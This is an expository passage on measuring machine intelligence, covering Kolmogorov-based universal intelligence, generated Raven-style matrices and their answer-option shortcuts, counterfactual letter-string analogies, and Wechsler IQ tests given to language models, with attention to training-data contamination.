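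The best-known objection is that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. Proving that no shorter program prints a given string would require running all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests limiting the set of environments, or using a measure of simplicity that also counts running time. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, which a practical test can only approximate. Statisticians accept a similar limit on tests of randomness, since no test can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Legg and Hutter's reply seems right, and AIQ avoids the calculation by sampling.

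A more damaging objection is that scores depend on the reference machine, the programming language in which program length is measured. Changing the language changes each complexity by a limited number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that in another language chess takes 1 bit, the left-button environment 11 and the switching environment 12. Each complexity has changed by nine bits, but the chess program now scores 0.5 and both learners score less than 0.001.

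Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no limit. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left button, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. In a language where this environment has a very short program, it dominates the sum, and following the rule is the best policy unless the rule's expected future reward is already very low. With a suitable language, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

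Legg and Veness had already accepted that bad reference machines exist, but they expected a simple and natural one to give sensible results. BF was the first they tried, and small changes to it left the results much the same. But they tested only one machine and some variations of it, and there is no agreed definition of "natural". They also note that a language built around lists would favour environments with lists in them. Choosing the language is therefore a judgement much like a publisher's choice of subtests for an IQ test. The resulting score can still show how well an agent performs in the sampled environments, but mathematics alone does not make it universal.

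Simple environments also dominate the sum. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest would carry about 95% of the weight, and many of these would be useless for testing, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. In the table above, a learner that mastered chess would gain less than 0.001. The BF sample was less skewed towards simple cases, with just under 40% of its programs having 10 symbols or fewer. Legg and Hutter defend the weighting because it favours agents that apply Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

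Hernández-Orallo responded by returning to the C-test, which gave each level of difficulty its own share of the score. The rule that generates a letter series is also its solution, but a very complicated interactive environment may have a very simple solution. Difficulty should therefore depend on the simplest policy that does well enough.

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, developed a practical measure along these lines. It shares little with Legg and Veness's AIQ except the name. They train neural networks of many sizes on a task, find the smallest one that reaches each level of performance, and add up the sizes. They also estimate how similar two tasks are by training a network on mixtures of both. The final score discounts overlap between tasks, so a system that does well on one task gains little from doing well on another that is nearly the same.

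This addresses a weakness of simple averages, but so far Pereyda and Holder have tried it on only six easy tasks, four in image recognition and two in pole balancing. They acknowledge that their similarity measure depends on which systems they use to calculate it. The complexity measure has the same problem because it depends on the choice of network, instead of the choice of reference machine, and a task that needs a large network of one design may need only a small one of another.

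### An endless supply of familiar items

Despite these faults, generated tests are attractive when contamination is a concern, because a computer can produce new items for every sitting and nobody has to keep a fixed set secret. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies this approach to current AI models, with an open-ended test of increasing complexity that avoids human-centred questions. If the items are complex enough, a system is very unlikely to have trained on the same ones, either exactly or in paraphrase. Very simple items offer less protection because there are so few of them. A test that gave 95% of its weight to 16 environments would be easy to memorise, however often someone drew a new sample.

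Even when test items are complex, a system can train on others of the same kind, because anyone who has the generator can produce unlimited practice material that resembles the test by design. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions, on random environments of varying size and complexity. The people they tested had no comparable preparation. The researchers acknowledge that this helped the program but do not report how much.

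According to Legg and Veness, Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test, which would make a very powerful agent's score less dependent on the reference machine. If the samples covered every kind of environment, an agent that learned from them would have learned to cope with anything. But the generators that researchers have built cover much less: letter series from a machine with three memory cells, networks of up to nine cells, and BF programs that stop within 1,000 steps. An agent can learn the patterns of one such generator and be no better at anything else. Testing it on more items from the same generator cannot reveal this, although items from a different generator might. François Chollet's rival definition of intelligence takes practice into account directly, because it is based on how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience.

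## Raven-style matrices generated for neural networks

In the late 2010s, researchers began using item generators on a large scale to train neural networks on figural matrices. Unlike language models, these networks did nothing except choose answers to matrices. Because the researchers knew every item in the training data, they could vary how much the test items differed from the training items and measure the effect on accuracy.

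### Solving one of Raven's matrices

The psychologist John Raven introduced the best-known matrix test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, in 1936. The test taker chooses the missing cell from a set of options, usually eight. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, give an easy example in which every cell contains a shape with lines through it. Three rules determine the missing cell:

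- Every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing shape is a square.
- Every row contains dark, striped and clear lines, one kind in each cell. The bottom row still lacks the dark kind.
- The lines keep the same direction along a row. They are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanting in the bottom row, so the missing line slants.

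The answer is a square with a dark slanting line. Some wrong options fit only one of the rules, so a person who stops early may pick one.

Harder items have more rules or less obvious ones. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule cover almost all the items in the advanced version of the test: a value stays the same along a row, a value rises or falls in steps, two figures combine to make a third, three values appear once each in every row, or two values appear once each and the remaining cell has neither. When 12 students took the test, the number of rules in an item accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between items.

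Raven's test suits the definition of fluid ability because it needs no vocabulary and very little schooling. According to Kunda et al. (2016), in *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test*, it also correlates strongly with many other intelligence tests, and psychologists consider it one of the best single-format measures of the general factor. Simple verbal, numerical and spatial tests correlate mainly with tests of the same content, but Raven's test correlates highly with complex reasoning tests whatever their content. Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and then had them solve it. Errors on the puzzle and errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77, which suggests that both depend on keeping track of several goals at once.

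Most of these people had to discover the rules for themselves. But there are so few types of rule that a coach can teach them. *How to Get Better* describes experiments in which students who watched a short video about the rules scored higher on a matrix test than students who watched an irrelevant one. Such gains do not reflect a change in ability, according to *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*.

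### Training on 1.2 million matrices

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, gave networks far more preparation than any coach could. They worked at the AI company DeepMind, where they wrote a program that made each item in four steps:

1. It drew one to four rules at random. Each rule combined a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes change steadily in shade along the rows or columns.
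2. It picked values that obeyed the rules, such as three of the ten available shades of grey.
3. It either kept the other attributes constant or let them vary at random as a distraction, while making sure that no extra rule appeared by accident.
4. It drew the eight cells and the eight options as small images.

Besides progression, the relations included one in which every row contains the same three values, and logical relations such as XOR, in which a line appears in the last cell if exactly one of the other two cells has it.

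The training set contained 1.2 million items. The basic test used new items from the same generator with the same settings, so the training and test items were deliberately of the same kind. Random guessing would get 12.5% right. The best network, which Barrett and colleagues designed to compare cells in pairs, got 62.6% right, while two standard image-recognition designs got 33% and 42%.

The researchers also made seven harder versions, each with test items that differed from the training items in one specific way. The table compares the best network's accuracy on these versions with its accuracy on unseen items like those it was trained on.

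| What was new in the test items | Accuracy on matching items (%) | Accuracy on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular items | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Sizes or shades between the training values | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Pairs of rules that had not occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Pairs of attributes that had not occurred together | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Rules that had not occurred at all | 63.4 | 19.0 |
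| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |
| Sizes or shades outside the training range | 69.3 | 17.2 |

The network did much better than chance on intermediate values and on new pairs of familiar rules, so it had not merely memorised whole patterns. But its accuracy fell most, by 52 points, when the values lay outside the training range. The rules stayed the same, but sizes and shades came from the lower half of the scale in training and the upper half in the test. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive values that were absent from its training, which would make the problem partly visual.

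That explanation works less well for the colour of shapes. The network had learned to apply XOR and other relations to the colour of lines, yet it scored exactly at chance when the test required rules about the colour of shapes. It may have learned to ignore shape colour, which was only a distraction in training. Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

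Two years later, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, raised the score on the basic test from 62.6% to 98.0%. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that the same network scored 57.8% on intermediate values and 14.9% on values outside the training range. Both scores are slightly lower than the original network's, so the improvement of 35 points on familiar items did not extend to these unfamiliar ones. Only nine of the 32 methods in their survey had results for all eight versions, so readers could not have made the full comparison for most methods.

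### Finding the answer without the matrix

In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of generated matrices with more varied layouts and more rules per item. It had 42,000 training items. People solved 84.4% of the matrices, and a network called CoPINet soon reached 91.4%, which looked superhuman.

The set had a flaw, however. Its generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. The eight options might then be:

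1. large black square
2. large grey triangle
3. small black triangle
4. large black triangle
5. large black circle
6. medium black triangle
7. large white triangle
8. large black pentagon

Six of the eight options are large, six are black and five are triangles. Only option 4 is a large black triangle, so anyone can find the answer by counting the most common values, without seeing the matrix.

Networks can learn this shortcut. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, three networks trained and tested on the answer options alone, without the matrix, scored between 71.9% and 94.2%, and two of them beat the human score. RAVEN therefore fails the first of the three conditions, because a network can answer an item without any ability to find rules.

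I-RAVEN, a repaired version of the set, keeps the matrices but replaces the incorrect answer options. In a typical item, three attributes take two values each, and the eight options are all the possible combinations. In the example above, every option would be a triangle or a square, large or small, and black or grey. Each value appears in four of the eight options, so counting values no longer helps. Networks shown only the answer options scored 12.2% to 14.2% on I-RAVEN, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

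CoPINet's accuracy fell from 91.4% on RAVEN to 46.1% on I-RAVEN. Part of its apparent skill must have come from using patterns in the answer options, though 46.1% is still well above chance. Another network reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN, so networks can learn to solve this kind of matrix without that shortcut.

An answers-only test is easy to run and useful for any multiple-choice set. An answers-only network scored 22.4% on Barrett and colleagues' matrices, so those options also contained clues to the right answer. Such a network scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR, another attempted repair of RAVEN. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) repeats the flawed design in its matrix task, where each wrong option differs from the right answer in exactly one attribute. Counting the most common attribute values might therefore reveal the answer wherever the options change different attributes. The benchmark can avoid the problem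 by having a model draw the missing cell, which a program then compares with the correct image.

### Reasoning models and longer rows

Language models can take the test in text if researchers describe each cell with numbers. In this example the numbers in each cell stand for shape, size and colour:

(2, 8, 4) (5, 8, 4) (9, 8, 4)

(5, 1, 6) (9, 1, 6) (2, 1, 6)

(9, 3, 7) (2, 3, 7) ?

Each complete row contains shapes 2, 5 and 9, and the bottom row is missing 5. Size and colour stay the same along a row, so the answer is (5, 3, 7). The text version is easier in one respect, because the researchers have already decided which features matter and measured them exactly.

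I-RAVEN's items and answers are online, so language models may have trained on them. For this reason, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) built a harder set, *I-RAVEN-X*, with rows of ten cells instead of three and up to 1,000 possible values per attribute instead of ten. They tested two reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. At its medium effort setting, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% on I-RAVEN and 81.0% on the harder set. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80.6% and 82.8% respectively. R1's score should have dropped if it had depended on recalling particular I-RAVEN items.

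But scores of 81% to 83% are less impressive than they seem, because a model can come close to them without learning arithmetic rules. In an arithmetic rule, the value in one cell is the sum or difference of the other two in its row. Only size and colour can follow such a rule, and each does so about a quarter of the time. Suppose a model masters every other rule and guesses at arithmetic. Each value appears in half of the options, so the model gets size right 3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 7/8 of the time, and colour equally often. It must get both right to solve the item, which happens about (7/8)² = 77% of the time.

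When Camposampiero and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older model, to predict each attribute separately, it got only 8.4% of the arithmetic values right but still scored 76.6% overall. The reasoning models scored just four to six points higher. They chose the right value in 61% and 66% of arithmetic cases, where guessing among the options would give 50%.

The researchers then made the descriptions less perfect, as they might be if a camera or an image-recognition program had produced them. They added up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values, such as a patterned background. They also replaced each exact value with three neighbouring values and their probabilities, so that 40 might become 39 with a probability of 0.2, 40 with 0.6 and 41 with 0.2.

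| Harder set, accuracy in % | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, nothing irrelevant | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Each change alone lowered accuracy moderately, but together they brought both models close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the models may be poor at reasoning with several uncertain quantities, or that the prompts had become too complicated. The second explanation is plausible, since adding ten irrelevant attributes alone increases the matrix from 87 numbers to 377. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to know how much of the drop reflects a weakness specific to these models. Both models also date from January 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

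Newer models are much better at matrices presented as pictures. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) used 141 abstract matrices, none of them from I-RAVEN. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% or 85%, depending on its effort setting, and people scored 88%. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 44%. Other 2026 models scored lower than Sol, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 60% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 46%.

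How the researchers drew the items seems to matter as much as the reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 86% on a separate set of matrices with pictures of real objects, but the two sets did not match item by item, so the picture set may have been easier in other ways. Contamination is also possible, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues adapted some of the abstract puzzles from public aptitude and civil-service tests, changing details such as shapes and counts but keeping the rule. If a model had trained on the originals, its training data would contain paraphrases of the test puzzles (paraphrase overlap).

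### A few dozen items and a million

A person who takes both parts of Raven's advanced test sees 48 items, while Barrett and colleagues' networks trained on 25,000 times as many. Psychologists treat even a few dozen items as meaningful practice. In *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) modelled how 765 military recruits improved with practice during a single 34-item test.

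Suppose a person and a network both get 84% of a set of matrices right. The person had to work out the kinds of rule mostly during the test, whereas the network was trained on thousands of examples of every kind and only has to recognise which ones apply, so its skill is closer to crystallised ability. Barrett and colleagues didn't publish a human score beside their networks' scores because they thought the comparison would mislead. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

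Comparing the number of items a network needs with the number a person needs is a little unfair to the network. A person already has years of experience with shapes, shades and sequences, whereas the network has to learn even what a triangle looks like from the training items. It might need many thousands of them to learn what people already know. Accuracy on unfamiliar values and rules is therefore better evidence than the item count of whether the network has learned to find rules. If it had used its million items to learn the basics and then to find rules, its accuracy should not drop from 98% to 15% when the shapes are darker or larger than those in training.

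The reasoning models handled the longer rows and larger numbers in I-RAVEN-X. However, I-RAVEN-X uses the same four types of rule as I-RAVEN, and the models may have learned these from published matrices.

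## Letter-string analogies in ordinary and altered alphabets

The items in I-RAVEN-X are both newer and harder than the published matrices. Letter-string analogies allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep an item's rule and replace only the alphabet.

### Puzzles made of letters

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s. In a typical one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what ijk changes to. Most people answer ijl, because d follows c and l follows k. But ijd also fits, on the rule "replace the last letter with d", so researchers who mark answers right or wrong rely on a convention about which rule is best.

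Letter-string analogies require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, whereas an analogy such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" requires some knowledge of bodies and tables. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) quote Hofstadter's hope of examining analogical reasoning in a "pure, uncontaminated way".

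### GPT-3 against university students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023, gave four kinds of analogy task to a late-2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3:

- Digit matrices, a text version of Raven's test. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 ?, the missing number is 6.
- Letter strings with six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. Some items had a further twist. If abcd changes to abce, for example, iijjkkll should change to iijjkkmm.
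- Word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D".
- Story analogies, in which the test taker picks the story whose causes and effects match those of another story.

Between 40 and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles took each task. GPT-3 beat their average on the digit matrices and the letter strings, though the best student got every matrix right. On the letter strings, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had got half the items right, GPT-3 would have got 64% right. On the stories, it did worse than the students but well above chance.

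Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. They had written the matrices and letter strings themselves so that the model could not have memorised them, which is a good defence against exact overlap. But according to Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, Webb and colleagues conceded during peer review that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string analogies, since a number of web pages discuss them, and this would be same-kind overlap. The digit matrices are safer because their format was new, although their rules come from Raven's test.

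Webb and colleagues also relied on the fact that people's scores on verbal, visual and mathematical analogies are highly correlated. They took GPT-3's success on the matrices as evidence that it had the core abilities behind analogy in general. This assumes that the human correlations hold for a language model, and the third condition requires evidence that they do.

### The same item in two alphabets

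Hodel and West put the 26 letters in a random order and printed the result above each question. The new alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e.

Here is one item in both alphabets:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | f g h i → f g h j | b f z t → b f z n |
| Question | u v w x → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Answer | u v w y | p d i s |

The rule in both columns is to replace the last letter with the next one in that column's alphabet. The positions also match, since each example uses the sixth to ninth letters and each question uses the 21st to 24th. A person can solve the shuffled version by finding c in the printed list and reading off the next letter, s. The shuffled version lacks only the familiar sequence that makes y come to mind after u v w x.

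Hodel and West also made some items harder by moving letters two places along the alphabet instead of one. With both alterations, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the original items. GPT-3 could still sort letters and remove repeated ones. Hodel and West suggest that these tasks were easier because every letter of the answer already appears in the question.

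In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of the items right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again with symbols.

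Stevenson and colleagues ran a similar test with easier items and newer models, all from 2024. They tested 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine with the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols.

| Accuracy in % | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
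| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored close to the adults and far above the children on the ordinary alphabet. With symbols, it scored 19 points below the children, although the rules were the same.

### Counterfactual tasks

Researchers call this kind of alteration a counterfactual task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced the method and applied it to eleven tasks, including programming, chess and guitar chords. They write a task as a function:

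y = f_w(x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, f is the procedure for getting from x to y, and w is the set of conditions people normally take for granted. The researcher changes w and keeps f the same. A model should then do about as well as before if it has learned the general procedure, but worse if it has learned only the usual case.

In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya illustrates the method with 27 + 62. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, the answer is 89. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, or nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, also nine, so the answer is 100.

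When GPT-4 had to answer two-digit additions directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23% in base 9. Wu and colleagues also checked whether it understood base 9 by asking much simpler questions about which number comes next. It got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the instructions can explain only a small part of the drop.

An altered task may also be harder in itself. The example above needs two carries in base 9 and none in base 10. Over many random additions this evens out, because the right-hand column carries about 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% in base 10. Comparing GPT-4's scores across other bases gives better evidence that familiarity matters. It scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer.

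A model whose accuracy drops sharply on altered tasks may still have some general procedure. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and showed it 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%. They also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones, and concluded that one model can both reason and recite. Other researchers have used a related method, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems.

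### Whether the shuffled alphabet tests counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffling the alphabet not only makes it less familiar but also requires the solver to convert each letter into its position in the list. This conversion takes precise counting, which language models were known to be bad at, so a model could reason well by analogy and still fail. If they are right, the altered items do not meet the first condition, because they call on a different ability from the intended one, and a low score is as misleading as a high one can be.

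To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. Given the shuffled item above, it could turn b f z t → b f z n into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, apply the same change to 21 22 23 24, and look up the 25th letter. Nobody told it to do this. In the published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 got 21.7% right without code and, with code, did about as well as people. The code-running version got 22.5% right when told not to use code, so the improvement came from using code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped only somewhat.

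The individual errors give some support to the counting explanation. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten items wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places along. In all nine, it assumed a gap of one instead of using code to measure the gap. It also got all 20 items wrong when it had to repair a faulty sequence, but 16 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In a sorting item, for instance, if x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the letters may have been sorted, or the second and fourth may have swapped places. About 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study also followed an alternative rule, so some answers marked wrong are reasonable.

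GPT-4 might also have seen the test items in training, since Hodel and West had put them online before its training data ended. Webb and colleagues therefore made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it as on the first.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the premise that solvers have to count. A solver can see that s follows c in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the puzzles, so that a solver would never need to know, for instance, that t comes eleven letters after i. GPT-4 could find adjacent letters, as the puzzles require. When asked directly, it named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet correctly essentially every time, and the previous letter in 97% of the cases that shuffling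 had affected.

Webb and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. This need not conflict with these results, because the tasks are different. Naming the letter after t is easier than noticing, when t changes to n, that n is the letter after t. Noticing how t and n are related is most of what it takes to find the rule, so it is hard to accept Webb and colleagues' view that this skill is a side requirement, like good eyesight in a driving test.

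Trouble with unfamiliar lists explains some of the failures. Stevenson and colleagues asked their four models to name letters one or two places before or after a given one. Llama 3.1 did well in the ordinary and Greek alphabets and badly in the symbol alphabet, which matches its results on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%.

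Trouble with counting is an even weaker explanation for a result from the digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position. People's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions on a simple matrix, so it had probably not misread the layout. But when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, in matrices whose rules did not depend on numerical order, GPT-4 still scored 79%, so it could handle some unfamiliar material without any code.

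The code experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule once the item was in a familiar form, and that it could choose that form itself. This counts against the view that it could only repeat analogies from its training data. However, 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10 is a very ordinary number pattern, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 reasoned as well about unfamiliar sequences as about familiar ones. Webb and colleagues accept that the code made the problem familiar, and answer that people also solve new problems by recasting them as old ones. That is true, but the people in these studies solved the problems without a computer's help.

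Yun, Sun and Pavlick, in *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, found something similar with a different method. Language models that did badly on a range of abstract tasks became nearly perfect at them after the researchers adjusted only the small set of parameters that encode the input. The models must already have had much of what they needed. But the improvement did not always carry over to other sets of problems, so it came partly from preparing for a particular test.

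### When people get worse too

People sometimes struggle with altered items. In Webb and colleagues' experiment with the shuffled alphabet, people did significantly worse when letters moved two places instead of one, averaging 51.5% when they moved two. Lewis and Mitchell found that people's accuracy dropped substantially when an item combined symbols with a further twist. With one twist, people averaged 36% over all alphabets and GPT-3 averaged 33%, but GPT-3's average excludes the symbol items.

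If an alteration lowers everyone's accuracy, it has probably made the items harder in general, so a model's drop provides little evidence about its training data. This weakens the argument based on the more complicated items, but not the one based on the simplest items, where adults and children did as well with symbols as with letters but all four models did much worse with symbols.

Hodel and West think human scores should have a limited role. Adults would presumably beat children on these puzzles, they argue, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. Hodel and West use human scores mainly to check that the altered items are fair. This seems right, since the important comparison is between a model's own scores on the ordinary and altered versions.

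### Models from 2025 and 2026

All the models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier, and most had to answer without reasoning at length first. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test to five newer models, with 600 items at each distance. They do not mention a code tool in their set-up.

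| Accuracy in % | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

GPT-4 scored about 22% without code. GPT-5.4 got 99% right in a shuffled alphabet, so it cannot do much better in the ordinary one, and its gap between alphabets has practically closed on this test. Even at its low effort setting, it scored 89% on the one-place items. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so the other models' gaps are unknown.

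Four of the five models beat the human average of 51.5% on the two-place items. That average comes from 97 people who were each paid three dollars to attempt six problems online in at most ten minutes. It is a low standard for a model that gets 97% right, and adults did much better on Stevenson and colleagues' easier items.

Results from newer models also call for caution because Long and colleagues used the same shuffled alphabet throughout, and it has been online with a set of problems since 2023. A model from 2026 may have been trained on this alphabet, which was not available when GPT-3 was trained. GLM-5.3's results suggest that exposure alone would not guarantee a high score, and GPT-5.4 may well do equally well with any other order of letters. Shuffling the alphabet afresh for every item would be an easy way to test this. It would still not remove same-kind overlap, because a developer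 can also train a model on any number of shuffled alphabets.

Results on other counterfactual tasks are less encouraging. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports on two small models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When rules in the problems contradicted ordinary knowledge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 75% to 41% and the smaller one's from 64% to 36%. The models tended to answer from prior knowledge instead of applying the new rule. Larger models may have a milder form of the same problem. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise the spelling in puzzles about real languages so that knowing the language no longer helps. They conclude that prior knowledge often inflates even the leading models' reasoning scores.

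## The Mensa and Wechsler tests given to chatbots

News reports about a chatbot's IQ usually rely on the Wechsler scale or on a set of matrix puzzles that Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs, has put online for anyone to try.

### ChatGPT's verbal IQ

In 2023 the Finnish clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five of the six verbal subtests in the third edition of the Wechsler scale, and described the result in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. Roivainen copied the exact questions into the chat. ChatGPT got the maximum score on general knowledge and on explaining how two things are alike, and solved every arithmetic problem. Its estimated verbal IQ was 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the norm sample.

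The scoring rules suit a chatbot. Someone who defines a gadget as "a thing like my phone" gets one point, and someone who calls it a small tool for a specific task gets two. ChatGPT got the second point because it writes long, detailed answers to almost everything. Roivainen had scored lower as a student, mainly for giving very brief answers.

The subtests on vocabulary and general knowledge have a more basic problem. A typical question is "What is the capital of Ukraine?" Most people have had roughly similar chances to learn such facts, so those who know more tend to be more curious, better educated or better at remembering. A model trained on trillions of words has had far more chances than any person, so a perfect score is little evidence of how well it learns. The first condition can therefore fail here even if no test question has ever leaked.

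Roivainen could not give ChatGPT the nonverbal subtests, but verbal and full-scale IQ are highly correlated in people, so its verbal score would make it very intelligent by human standards. Roivainen doubted this because ChatGPT failed a riddle asking for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, replying that it did not have enough context to know which Sebastian was meant. One riddle is only an anecdote, but once chatbots could accept images, researchers could check whether a high verbal score predicted a high score on the rest of the test.

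### Ten models on the Wechsler scale

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the researchers worked at Google. They turned each item into a prompt, kept the manual's instructions where they could, and had two clinical psychologists score the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They could not calculate a Full Scale IQ because they left out the processing speed subtests and the one that uses physical blocks.

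Some of the manual's instructions confused the models. When told to listen, one answered that it was a text-based assistant and could not hear the numbers. Other adaptations helped them, because a model has the whole problem in its input while it answers, unlike a person who has only heard it read aloud.

Six of the ten models could process pictures. The table gives scores for four of these and for Gemini Nano, a small model that took only the text subtests.

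| | Verbal | Working memory | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | – |

GPT-4o's verbal score is 83 points above its visual score. About 0.2% of the people in the norm sample had a gap that large. A psychologist might reasonably predict a person's visual score from their verbal score, but the same prediction for GPT-4o would have been far too high.

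Gemini Nano's results were odd even within the text subtests. It got the top score for general knowledge, but its vocabulary score was at the 2nd percentile. It could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards, a difference found in about 1% of people. The other nine models all got the maximum on the digit subtest. Roivainen had left this subtest out, arguing that ChatGPT has no short-term memory to measure, which agrees with the earlier point that the digits stay in a model's input.

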